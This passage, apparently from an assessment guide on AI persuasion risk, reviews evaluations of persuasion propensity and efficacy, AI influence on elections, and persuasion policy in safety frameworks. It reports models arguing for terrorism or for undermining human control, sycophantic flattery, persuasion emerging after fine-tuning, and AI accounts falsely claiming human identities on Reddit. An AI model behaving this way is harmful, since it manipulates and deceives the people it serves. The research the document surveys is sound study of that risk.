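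Kowal and colleagues count attempts at persuasion because an argument that fails with one person may succeed with someone more vulnerable, and because even a tiny success rate could be disastrous on subjects such as terrorism. But this method counts a clumsy message as much as a brilliant one. The definition of an attempt also includes honest argument, so APE measures which positions a model will argue for, not whether it uses manipulation to do so.

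In the first round of tests, models that almost always refused direct requests for help with a crime often agreed to persuade someone else to commit one. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for joining the terrorist group ISIS, and that even the cautious Claude Opus 4 tried to persuade in about 30% of cases on the most harmful topics. After the researchers told Google about their findings, a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was more than 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme positions. FAR.AI's newsletter, *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, also reports large reductions in this willingness for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

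In February 2026 the team tested three newer models. The table shows how often each model tried to persuade on the plainly harmful topics, with two older models for comparison.

| Model and setting | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | About 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| GPT-5.1 | Near zero |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Near zero |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Nearly all |
| Gemini 3 Pro, less insistent prompt | 75% |
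| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | About 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | About 25% |

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that OpenAI and Anthropic had improved and Google had got worse. The results for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 show that a developer can make a capable model refuse nearly all of these requests. However, both models still argued for most conspiracy theories, and they refused only 15–20% of the time on conspiracy theories and on statements about undermining human control.

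How often Gemini 3 Pro attempts persuasion depends on how long it reasons before replying. At the high reasoning setting, its rate was below the 35% recorded for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 stayed near zero at every setting, so more reasoning does not lower the rate in every model. Rates rose and fell sharply between Gemini Pro releases, with no overall trend. Assessors should therefore record the exact version and setting, and test every setting that customers can choose.

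Newer models have replaced all three, and FAR.AI does not appear to have published APE results for the newer ones. In a five-week training project in January 2026, Begmuratov ran part of the test on four open models. The models attempted persuasion on 85% to 100% of 100 conspiracy statements. This was a small replication by one person, but it shows that outsiders can run the test with few resources. It also shows that several models that will promote conspiracy theories are already available.

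### Cheaper substitutes for human participants

APE needs no human participants because it does not measure whether anyone changes their mind. Efficacy tests, which do measure this, usually need hundreds or thousands of participants, and developers release models faster than researchers can recruit that many people. Several groups have therefore replaced the participants with models, or asked people to rate arguments instead of reporting whether their own views changed.

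Alongside the human studies, Akbulut and colleagues had a model play the participant, with high or low expertise and high or low resistance. The judge found tactics in 64.5% of Gemini 3 Pro's replies to these simulated participants when the prompt asked for tactics, 22.3% when it gave only a persuasive goal, and 1.9% when it gave no such goal. The conditions ranked in the same order as in conversations with real people, but both rates with a goal were more than twice as high. The researchers attribute the gap to differences between real and simulated participants. A simulation can help a developer compare two versions of a model, but it may give a very inaccurate estimate of how often real users will encounter manipulation.

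Simulating a change of belief is harder. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compares an ordinary language model as the listener with one whose beliefs follow an explicit network of probabilities. With the same naive persuader, the ordinary model's belief shifted by +0.076 and the network-based model's by −0.069. The choice of listener also changed how leading models ranked as persuaders. The network-based model scored higher for human likeness (81.3 against 64.7), but a language model gave those scores, so they are weak evidence that it responds as people do.

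A better check is to compare simulated listeners with people who have faced the same arguments. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) shows models arguments that people have already judged and compares the models' changes of belief with those the people confirmed. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) builds a "digital twin" of each participant, a model that is given the person's demographic details and personality scores and then shown what that person saw. Before accepting an efficacy figure from a simulation, an assessor should ask for such a comparison on the same subject and with a similar audience.

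**Persuasion between models.** In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten models try to persuade another model. The ten models moved the target model's attitude in the intended direction in 82.2% to 98.8% of conversations and manipulated its vote in 65.3% to 94.4%, rates far above any in the human experiments. The researchers say the target model has a "compliance-obedience bias" because training rewards it for pleasing whoever it is talking to.

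The two tests also rank the models' persuasiveness differently. ByteDance's Doubao came last at changing attitudes and first at changing votes. Across the ten models, the two rankings have a correlation of about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. When the researchers trained a small target model to resist persuasion, its average shift against the same persuaders fell by 62%. They present this training as a safeguard for AI agents, and it may be useful. The drop also shows that the score depends heavily on the target, so an assessor can't use it to determine how far the same persuaders would move people.

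One of OpenAI's earlier tests, ChangeMyView, is named after a Reddit forum. According to Kowal and colleagues, it uses material from one group of people and asks another group how persuasive the arguments are. This is cheaper and safer than a live experiment, but the raters report their impression of an argument, not a change in their own minds. The test also leaves out conversation, where a model can respond to a listener's particular doubts, so a ranking based on single replies may not hold for chatbots.

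In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money, and in MakeMeSay it tries to make the other say a keyword. A computer can score the outcome of both games, which makes it easy to compare successive models. But the target model has no money of its own to lose, and tricking it into saying a word has little in common with changing a voter's mind. A high score is a reason to test the model on people, but a low score would be reassuring only if someone had shown that models that fail at the games also fail to influence people.

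Model judges are more reliable at detecting something visible in the text, such as a refusal or a threat. Kowal and colleagues found that their evaluator agreed closely with human raters on whether a message was an attempt to persuade, but they report that models have had limited success at predicting which arguments people will find persuasive. An assessor can therefore use a judge to count attempts, and with more caution to count tactics, but shouldn't use one to estimate how well the attempts work.

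### Influence that nobody asked for

All of these tests give the model a position to argue for. To find unrequested influence, researchers have to give it an ordinary task and look for persuasion in its replies. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into questions. They simulated 6,000 conversations with five models, half of them without instructions to persuade. In the half without instructions, another model found at least one persuasive technique in all but three of the 7,657 replies, compared with 63.4% of 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts.

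The result is less alarming than it sounds because the list of 40 techniques includes logical argument and encouragement. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9% of the models' replies. Encouragement appeared in 19.6% overall and in 53.1% in conversations about mental health. A reply to someone with depression would probably be bad if it contained neither. The Reddit comments contained threats and more appeals to negative emotion than the models' replies. Poungpeth and colleagues show that models almost always present reasons and frame choices, but they did not measure whether this changes anyone's beliefs.

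Further training can also make unrequested persuasion more common. *Emergent Persuasion* (2025) reports that models trained on examples of persuasion about harmless subjects became more likely to persuade people on controversial and harmful ones without being told to. Adjusting a model's internal activity to bring out particular personality traits did not reliably have this effect. A firm that trains a sales assistant on its best sales calls therefore has to test the assistant again afterward, because tests of the original model would not reveal any such change.

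#### Writing assistants

The clearest evidence that such influence affects people's opinions comes from writing assistants. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote without help, and others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest text favouring one side. Another 500 people judged the opinions in the posts, and the writers answered a survey about their own attitudes.

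The assistant's slant affected both the posts and the writers' later survey answers. The change in the posts could simply mean that people accepted convenient text, but the survey answers suggest that their opinions moved too. However, writing an argument can itself shift the writer's view, and because the survey came straight after the writing, the experiment doesn't show how long the shift lasted.

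*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation. The people it studied accepted only suggestions they agreed with, but the assistant determined which ideas they saw. Someone who agrees with one point in favour of social media and one against it might see only the favourable point and write a favourable post. The paper's evidence is not strictly causal, and it limits its strongest claims to assistants with a definite slant. If the explanation is right, a count of manipulative tactics would miss this influence, since each suggestion can be true and polite.

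The length of suggestions may also matter. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced users' opinions more than shorter ones. An assistant that drafts a whole email may therefore have more influence than one that completes the next word, but an assessor would have to test this on the specific product.

#### Flattery

Experiments on flattery give people a model that agrees with them and measure how this affects their judgement or relationships. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes a live experiment in which 800 people talked to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version treated the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other treated them as unreasonable and unacceptable. The paper concludes that flattery makes people less inclined to act for the good of others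 and more dependent on the AI. It also reports that leading commercial models endorse users' actions about as often as the flattering version did.

One version flatters the user and the other condemns them, so a difference between the groups could come from the praise, the condemnation or both. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) addresses this by comparing a flattering model with a neutral one that presents several perspectives, and two of its studies add a model that challenges the user. The harm named in the title develops over time and concerns how people feel about other people, so an experiment that measured only opinions after a single chat would miss it.

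Researchers who instruct a model to flatter still have to show that ordinary models do the same. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) includes an unmodified GPT model in its comparison. Its 557 participants tried to work out a hidden rule and rated their confidence. They received feedback that tended to confirm their guess, feedback that tended to contradict it, or the unmodified model's feedback. This design suits the study of flattery because the rule has a right answer, so researchers can tell whether people became more confident without getting closer to it.

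#### Slant in default answers

A chatbot can also pass on a moral outlook when nobody has asked it to argue for a policy. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) had people talk to a model that favoured either deontological ethics, which judges actions by rules and duties, or utilitarian ethics, which judges them by their consequences. Each version moved people towards its own outlook. The deontological version also made them more negative about new policies. For the death penalty, the shift in outlook reduced voting intentions by 0.30 on the study's scale (interval 0.08 to 0.57), although agreement with the policy did not change. The shift towards utilitarian ethics had no significant effect on policy views.

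The estimate of 0.30 depends on the assumption that nothing else changed both people's moral outlook and their vote, which random assignment can't guarantee. The effect on moral outlook is better supported. Such conversations can influence political views without containing partisan statements, so an assessor who looked only for those statements would miss the influence.

People are easier to influence when they don't suspect a slant. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), chatbots tried to correct people's misconceptions, and some participants were first warned that the model was biased towards the opposing party. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.93 points with a milder warning (a 23% smaller effect) and by 0.86 with a strong one (28% smaller). The warnings weakened persuasion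 that would have made people better informed. Most of the effect remained, though, so an assessor can't assume that users who know about a slant will discount it fully.

### How to read high propensity with low efficacy

Suppose a developer gives a new model only a covert goal. A judge finds manipulative tactics in 25% of its replies, up from 9% for its predecessor. Among people who began on the opposite side, 200 out of 500 (40%) end up on the model's side, compared with 190 out of 500 (38%) in a group that read static cards.

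The assessor should first check the 25% figure, because the judge may be wrong, by having people read a sample of the replies, including some the judge did not flag. If they confirm the rate, and tactics are equally likely in every reply, a conversation with five replies has a 76% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.75⁵). Most users would then encounter manipulation. This is process harm whether or not their beliefs changed, and it is reason enough to change the model's training.

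The efficacy result needs more caution because the model's advantage over the cards is 2 percentage points, with an interval from about −4 to 8. This makes a very large advantage unlikely, but not a moderate one, and an effect of 5 points could matter in a close election. Kowal and colleagues raised a similar objection to Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, which found more manipulation than in earlier models but no evidence of greater efficacy. The estimated odds of a flipped belief had more than doubled since Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the intervals were very wide. Kowal and colleagues think the model had probably become more effective, which is a reasonable guess from the estimate, but the intervals are also consistent with no change.

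The 2 points are only the effect the model adds to that of the cards, so the assessor needs a group that saw no message to estimate the model's whole effect. The assessor could also learn little about finance from a result on health. A prompt that gives only a goal may not bring out the model's full ability, so the assessor should repeat the test with the information prompt.

After a developer trains a model to use fewer manipulative tactics, the assessor should measure both propensity and efficacy again. A model that no longer appeals to fear may present more facts instead, which could make it more persuasive than before.

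## Estimating the effect outside experiments

Researchers pay people to finish a conversation with a chatbot, but a campaign has to find voters who will start one without being paid. To estimate the effect in a real election from an experiment, an assessor has to know how many people the campaign reached, how many replied and how long they stayed, whether the opposing campaign also reached them, and how much of any change in their views lasted until they voted.

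### A texting firm in the 2026 midterms

Before the election, Vector Political told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts, which led to over 35,000 conversations. In the US experiment by Lin and colleagues, about one person in 25 changed their stated vote after talking to a partisan chatbot, and about a third of the persuasive effect remained a month later, according to AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters, studies show*. Together these figures give a first estimate:

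- 3,000,000 texts × 1.17% = about 35,000 conversations
- 35,000 × 1/25 = 1,400 changed votes
- 1,400 × 1/3 = about 470 votes still changed after a month

At that rate, Vector sent about 6,400 texts for each vote that stayed changed. The total covers all its clients, so if 20 races had shared the work equally, each candidate would have gained about 23 votes. Ace Parsi's campaign in West Virginia sent 23,000 texts and had about 400 conversations (1.7%). That would mean 16 changed votes, five of them still changed after a month.

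The estimate depends on several assumptions, and most of them probably make it too high.

| Assumption | Reason to doubt it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation is with a different voter, and the bot tries to persuade | Some clients only want to hear what voters care about | Too high |
| People who reply resemble the paid participants | They may already support the candidate, or reply only to argue | Either way |
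| Texting persuades as well as a chat on a website | Texts are shorter and slower | Too high |
| People vote as they say they will | Participants could change their answer at no cost | Too high |
| The other side does not respond | Opponents also text, advertise and knock on doors | Too high |
| A third of the changed votes last until the election | The third refers to ratings of candidates, and a campaign can text closer to election day | Either way |
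| The texts affect nobody who doesn't reply | Nearly 3 million texts went unanswered, and some people will have read them | Too low |
| The bot wins votes only by changing preferences | It may also persuade supporters to turn out | Too low |

The figure of 1 in 25 is hard to interpret. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) describes the 1 in 25 as people who moved from not supporting the chatbot's candidate to supporting them. *AI Is Incredibly Good at Changing Voters' Minds, New Research Finds* (Wilkins) gives 1 in 21 for the Harris bot and 1 in 35 for the Trump bot. But in their supplement, Lin and colleagues report smaller changes across all participants. The share who would vote for Harris rose by 2.13 percentage points after a chat with the Harris bot (interval 1.21 to 3.05), and the share who would vote for Trump rose by 1.41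 points after a chat with the Trump bot (0.57 to 2.26).

Both sets of figures could be right if the 1 in 25 excludes people who already supported the bot's candidate, perhaps half the sample. The lower figures would then apply to a campaign that texts both supporters and opponents. The average of those figures, 1.77%, gives 620 changed votes instead of 1,400.

The same supplement suggests that the bots also affected turnout. After talking to their own candidate's bot, Harris supporters rated their likelihood of voting 2.37 points higher and Trump supporters 2.64 points higher. If half of Vector's 35,000 conversations were with supporters, and each supporter became 2.5 percentage points more likely to vote, the campaigns would gain about 440 votes before any fading of the effect. This estimate is generous because people overstate their intention to vote, and in the Canadian experiment neither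 bot significantly raised the stated likelihood of voting among its candidate's supporters.

### Why a text exchange may do less

Chatbots are persuasive in experiments because they supply a lot of information quickly, which is hard to do in text messages. Vector's bots also rely on deep canvassing, one of the weakest strategies in the levers study.

Santalucia told CBS News that 10% to 20% of the people who reply stay in the conversation for at least an hour. The median chat in the US experiment lasted about six minutes, but the two times are not comparable. Vector's replies are delayed, partly because a second bot checks them, and a voter may put the phone down between messages, so an hour of texting could contain no more argument than six minutes on a website. The other 80% to 90% of people who reply leave sooner, some perhaps after one exchange.

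Voters also know which side the bot is on, and *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that warnings of bias weakened persuasion. The estimate may already include some of this reduction, because participants in the US experiment knew the bot's purpose too.

A campaign's net effect also depends on its opponents. The *Nature* commentary *AI chatbots can persuade voters* points out that people outside an experiment meet many competing messages and can ignore any of them. Two rival bots will seldom talk to the same voter. If each had a reply rate of 1.2% and replies were independent, only about one voter in 7,000 would reply to both. But each side can still win votes from different people, and these gains offset each other in the total. If Vector's clients gained 470 lasting votes and rival firms gained 400 in the same races, the net gain would be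 70.

Previous research also supports a low estimate. According to the *Science* commentary *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, information in political messages reliably persuades people, but the average persuasive effect of a US campaign is often zero.

### How much the answer varies

The next table changes one input at a time, then combines the lowest and the highest values.

| Change | Conversations | Votes changed | Left after a month |
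|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35,000 | 1,400 | 470 |
| Reply rate of 1.7%, as in Parsi's campaign | 51,000 | 2,040 | 680 |
| 1.77% change their vote, as in the supplement | 35,000 | 620 | 210 |
| Only conversations of an hour or more have an effect (10%) | 3,500 | 140 | 47 |
| 1 in 10 change their vote, AFP's figure for Canada and Poland | 35,000 | 3,500 | 1,170 |
| 42% of the effect lasts, the top figure in the levers study | 35,000 | 1,400 | 590 |
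| All the low values | 3,500 | 62 | 21 |
| All the high values | 51,000 | 5,100 | 2,140 |

The highest result is about 100 times the lowest, but the range is still informative. Spread across many races, none of these totals is likely to change any result that isn't extremely close, but 2,140 votes in one district could decide a close race. An assessor should therefore ask a texting firm how its conversations were distributed across districts before trying to refine the estimate of the persuasive effect.

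A campaign could replace several of the assumptions with a measurement, but a simple randomized experiment would be too imprecise to detect an effect as small as the first estimate suggests. The lasting effect in that estimate is 470 votes per 3 million texts, or 0.016 percentage points. If researchers texted a random half of 3 million voters, the 95% interval would extend about 0.11 points either side of the result, seven times the size of the effect, even if they could learn how everyone voted.

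A better design, which researchers already use to study door-to-door canvassing, compares only the people who reply. The bot would talk politics with a random half of them and discuss something neutral with the rest. If each half had 17,500 people and all of them answered a survey, researchers could measure a four-point difference to within about one point. They would still have to check whether one kind of conversation made people less willing to answer the survey.

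### Voters who went to a chatbot themselves

A voter who asks ChatGPT about a race is already paying attention, so the low reply rate that limits a texting campaign does not apply. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He usually votes Republican but rejects candidates from the Make America Great Again movement. ChatGPT told him it shouldn't try to tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. Other voters used chatbots for minor races with little news coverage.

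Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) reports a survey of 5,273 US adults, conducted from 12 to 18 October, in which 8% were using chatbots for election information. The share was 11% among adults under 50 and 4% among those older. Of the people using chatbots this way, 76% asked where candidates stood on the issues, 71% checked things they had heard or read, and 40%, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to vote.

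Other estimates of use are higher. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (caucusai, 2026) reports that 15% of voters would seek information from chatbots. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026), by researchers at Princeton, cites a survey in which 40% of adults had used AI for election-related information. Question wording probably explains much of the gap. Many people also see AI summaries in search results without thinking of them as a chatbot.

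#### Who gets a recommendation

Researchers at Yale studied how chatbots respond when voters ask for help choosing a candidate. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that about 2,500 people who used chatbots at least weekly, from 35 states with Senate races, took part in October 2026. They talked to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini in their own words, and 36% asked for help choosing a candidate. When users asked for a choice without describing their views, only Grok made recommendations with any regularity, in 14% of such conversations. After users had shared their views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%, with Grok and Gemini in between.

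The Princeton audit seems to contradict this. In the last days before the election, 160 people in five states sent questions through their own ChatGPT accounts, and CITP Blog reports an outright recommendation in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. But the Princeton questions named a single priority, such as the cost of living, while people in the Yale study could explain their views over several turns. The researchers may also have used different criteria to distinguish a recommendation from a comparison. An assessor who tests a chatbot only with single questions could therefore conclude that it almost never recommends a candidate, when it often does so later in a conversation.

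The Princeton researchers repeated their audit between 11 and 14 November with 167 people. *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (CITP Blog, 2026) reports that this time ChatGPT named a better match in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%), and most of the candidates it named were Democrats. Before the election, 78% of answers to requests for voting advice had cited Democracy Works, an official source of voting information that OpenAI had built into ChatGPT, but none did afterwards. OpenAI may have changed the product, but the answers may also have been affected by the change in the question from "Who should I vote for?" to "Who should I have voted for?"

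#### Whether the advice changes votes

The Yale study did not establish whether the recommendations affected anyone's vote. An assessor cannot apply the 1-in-25 figure to them either, because it comes from chatbots instructed to support one candidate. A chatbot that bases its recommendation on what the user has just said may often name the candidate she would have chosen anyway.

The Princeton results are consistent with this. Each participant asked every question twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Two AI judges rated the slant of the answers on a seven-point scale. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the scale. In CITP Blog's comparison of answers with and without memory, the version with memory was closer to the user's party by a point or more in 19% of cases and further from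 it by that much in 14%. After the election, the shift was 0.08 standard deviations and no longer statistically significant.

Such a slant would mostly reinforce existing preferences, and its effects on Democrats and Republicans would partly cancel out in the vote count. It could still leave people worse informed. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher, told NPR he worries that users come away more confident without having learned more about the world.

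Factual errors may do more damage than slant. In October, researchers from the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested chatbots on questions about how to vote. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 5.9% of the answers contained an error that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic replied that some of its safeguards may have been inactive because the researchers ran part of the test through a developer interface instead of the consumer app. The researchers said a separate comparison found similar results in both.

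Pew found that 40% of the 8% used chatbots to ask about registration, polling places or voting by mail. If each asked one question and 5.9% got a misleading answer, that would be roughly one adult in 530. Most would probably still have voted, because they were already registered or checked elsewhere. But anyone who missed a deadline as a result would have lost their vote, whatever they believed about the candidates.

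Campaigns have noticed that voters consult chatbots. Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* describes CampSight, a system that shows candidates what chatbots say about them. When voters asked about a transit board election in the Denver area, chatbots seemed to have no information about the office, so one candidate created profiles for himself and his opponents on the election website Ballotpedia. This made voters better informed. But a campaign could use the same method to spread a slanted account of an opponent, much as the "Pravda" network tries to influence chatbots with pro-Kremlin articles.

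### Influence operations that used language models

Covert operators don't publish their reply rates, so most of what outsiders know comes from AI developers that caught them. In April 2025, Anthropic described a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts on Facebook and X for clients with interests in several countries. Claude wrote comments in each persona's voice and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The fake accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of the posts went viral, but the operators seem to have cared more about maintaining long-lasting accounts with moderate political views than about becoming popular quickly.

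OpenAI's threat report of June 2025 describes cruder operations. A marketing firm in the Philippines used ChatGPT to write many short TikTok and Facebook comments supporting President Marcos. Another operation, which OpenAI traced to China, used it to write comments criticizing a Taiwanese game that opposes the Chinese Communist Party, and then an article claiming that the game had been widely criticized. OpenAI found that most such operations reached few real people, and that using AI had not generally brought them more engagement.

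The operation against the game shows why likes, comments and followers are poor evidence of changed beliefs. The same people can produce both a post and the apparent reaction to it, and contractors who report to a client or a superior have a reason to exaggerate. Real users may share a post because they already agree with it or because they want to mock it. Others may change their minds after reading it but leave no trace. If a post has 500 likes and 400 come from the operator's own accounts, the other 100 may all come from people who already held that view.

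Independent researchers have measured persuasion more directly in one case. *Generative propaganda* (Morgan Wack and colleagues, 2025) studied DCWeekly, a website with links to a Russian influence operation. In 2023, the site began using an OpenAI model to rewrite articles, and it then published more articles on a wider range of subjects. In a survey experiment, people found the later articles about as persuasive and credible as the earlier ones. The model therefore seems to have let the operators write more without losing quality. But the experiment showed people the articles, so it gives little evidence of how many would have found and read them on their own.

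Developers' threat reports are also incomplete. An operation that runs an open model on its own computers leaves no record with a developer, and the most careful operations that use commercial models are the least likely to appear in a report. Engagement in known cases may be low partly because clumsy operations are easier to catch.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to avoid the artificial setting of a survey by running AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments from November 2024 to March 2025, and the researchers did not tell the forum's users that a model had written them.

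The researchers compared three versions of the model. The first received only the post. The second also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from their posting history. The researchers trained the third on comments that had succeeded on the forum. They measured success by the forum's "delta", an award users give to a comment that has changed their view.

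In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that about 17% of the basic version's comments earned a delta, compared with 18% for the personalised version and 9% for the version trained on earlier comments. Human commenters earned one about 3% of the time. The small gap between the basic and personalised versions is consistent with the levers study, in which personal details added little.

The comparison with humans is much weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI commenters, and many people on the forum write quick remarks with little hope of a delta. Posters also come to the forum willing to change their minds, and can award a delta for one good point while keeping most of their opinion. Deltas at least show that the posters themselves acknowledged being persuaded, which is better evidence than likes or other people's ratings.

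The ethical objections were more serious. In April 2025, the forum's moderators revealed the experiment and said that its users had never agreed to take part. Some accounts had claimed to be a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. These false claims about experience count as process harm because they were made to people who had no reason to suspect they were reading a machine's writing. The researchers had told the model in its prompt that users had given informed consent. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with material from the forum without experimenting on its users.

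The researchers replied that people would have behaved differently if they had known, that a team member had checked every comment for harm, and that the public needed to know what malicious actors could do. The first point is true, but it applies to nearly every study that deceives people. Researchers usually deal with it by getting participants' consent first and revealing the study's exact purpose later. The university's ethics committee had advised the team to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding.

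Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews. The team decided not to publish, so the figures never went through peer review. They are a reason to study real forums with consent, but an assessor shouldn't include them in an estimate.

### The sceptics' case and two replies

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay are among the best-known sceptics about AI's effect on elections. In a 2023 article with Hugo Mercier, they argued that more false content does not mean people consume more of it, since they already ignore most of what is available. They also argued that more convincing fakes would add little, because existing methods of deception are cheap and effective enough, and that tailored messages would still have to reach their targets and overcome the usual resistance to political persuasion.

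In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Simon and Altay applied this reasoning to elections. They concluded that predictions of large effects in 2024 had not come true, and that attention to AI could distract from older problems, such as politicians who lie or restrict voting. Meta, for instance, had reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

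One reply to the sceptics is that 2024 was too early, because few campaigns could then hold thousands of conversations at once. By mid-2026, according to a survey cited by Marketplace, 87% of campaigns and strategists used AI, though that figure covers every use, including drafting emails. The evidence from 2026 also supports the sceptics in part. Nearly 99% of Vector's texts led to no conversation, and Pew found that only 8% of adults used chatbots for election information. Asharq Al-Awsat reports that Anthropic examined 250,000 conversations with Claude in October and found that 0.51% concerned elections or voting. About 0.002%, or five conversations, contained requests that broke its rules on election integrity.

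The other reply is that researchers may have missed the effects. Fact-checkers rarely see private chats and often can't tell who wrote a text, so Meta's count is weak evidence about private chats or text of unknown authorship. The calculation for Vector also shows that a texting campaign could win hundreds of votes without any survey detecting it. These are good reasons not to treat missing evidence as proof of no effect. But only small effects would go undetected in this way, which is consistent with the sceptics' main claim that the effects are small.

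Their case is weakest for an assistant that is deliberately biased. Suppose a supplier made its chatbot argue for one candidate whenever someone asked how to vote, and the 3% of adults in Pew's survey who asked a chatbot this all used that one. If one in 25 of them changed their vote, about 0.1% of adults would switch. In the survey with the highest figure, 40% had used AI for election information. If they all heard the same arguments and switched at the same rate, 1.6% of adults would change their vote, enough to decide many close elections. Nothing in the 2026 audits suggests bias on that scale. An audit like Princeton's could reveal such bias before the vote, without having to detect its effect in the election result.

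## Deciding whether persuasion belongs in a developer's severe-risk framework

Estimates so far suggest that AI persuasion has had small effects on elections, but a developer about to release a new model has to judge whether that model could contribute to severe harm and whether anyone would find out in time. Large developers explain how they decide this in safety frameworks, which are policies that name the capabilities dangerous enough to delay a release. To cover persuasion, a framework needs to define severe harm, set a capability threshold, include a test that can detect when a model reaches it, and state what the developer will do if one does.

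OpenAI's approach to biological weapons shows how these parts fit together. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests models on the stages of making a weapon, and it doesn't release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. Each part depends on the others. Without a test, for example, no model would ever officially reach the threshold.

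### How OpenAI added persuasion and then removed it

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a beta from December 2023, rated persuasion risk as Low, Medium, High or Critical. Medium meant text about as persuasive as ordinary human writing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz paraphrases High as the skill of a "country-wide change agent". A Critical model could get almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI could not release a model while its risk stayed High, or continue training one while its risk stayed Critical. It rated GPT-4o (narrowly), o1, o3-mini, deep research and GPT-4.5 Medium for persuasion, so the category never blocked a release.

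This version had all four parts on paper, but the test was weak. OpenAI's tests included ChangeMyView and the games MakeMePay and MakeMeSay, none of which measures the followers, money and media access that someone also needs to change a whole country. Models have since beaten champion debaters in short chats. That is well above Medium, but it is hard to say whether it reaches High.

In April 2025, version 2 removed the category. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. OpenAI gave two reasons in the framework. The first was that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as the state laws it was supporting in Florida and California on labelling the origin of content. The second was that persuasion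 did not meet the criteria for inclusion, which are the five conditions in the table. A risk must meet all five. OpenAI did not say which ones persuasion failed, so the right-hand column is an independent attempt to apply them.

| Criterion | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|
| Plausible: there is a causal path to severe harm | Yes for mass fraud, though the path to war or a lasting loss of collective judgement is longer |
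| Measurable: tests closely track the potential for severe harm | Partly, since experiments measure opinions, signatures and small donations |
| Severe: thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost | Doubtful, and a manipulated election has no agreed cost in deaths or dollars |
| Net new: impossible at that scale or cost, or for that actor, with the tools of 2021 | Probably, because nobody could then hold thousands of tailored conversations at once for so little money |
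| Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly repair it | Sometimes: an election result usually stands, but a voter can change her mind back |

The severity criterion is the hardest to meet. Suppose a fraudster sends 100 million messages, 0.5% of recipients reply, and each victim loses $5,000. Even if all 500,000 people who replied made a payment, the loss would be $2.5 billion. It would take forty such fraudsters, all with perfect success, to reach the $100 billion threshold. Persuasion could still meet the criterion in principle, but the threshold is so high that a large improvement in a model's persuasiveness would make little difference to the decision.

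Mowshowitz thinks the only technical ground for exclusion was the last criterion, which Meta had proposed first. But OpenAI referred to its definition of severe harm when explaining the exclusion, so severity probably mattered at least as much.

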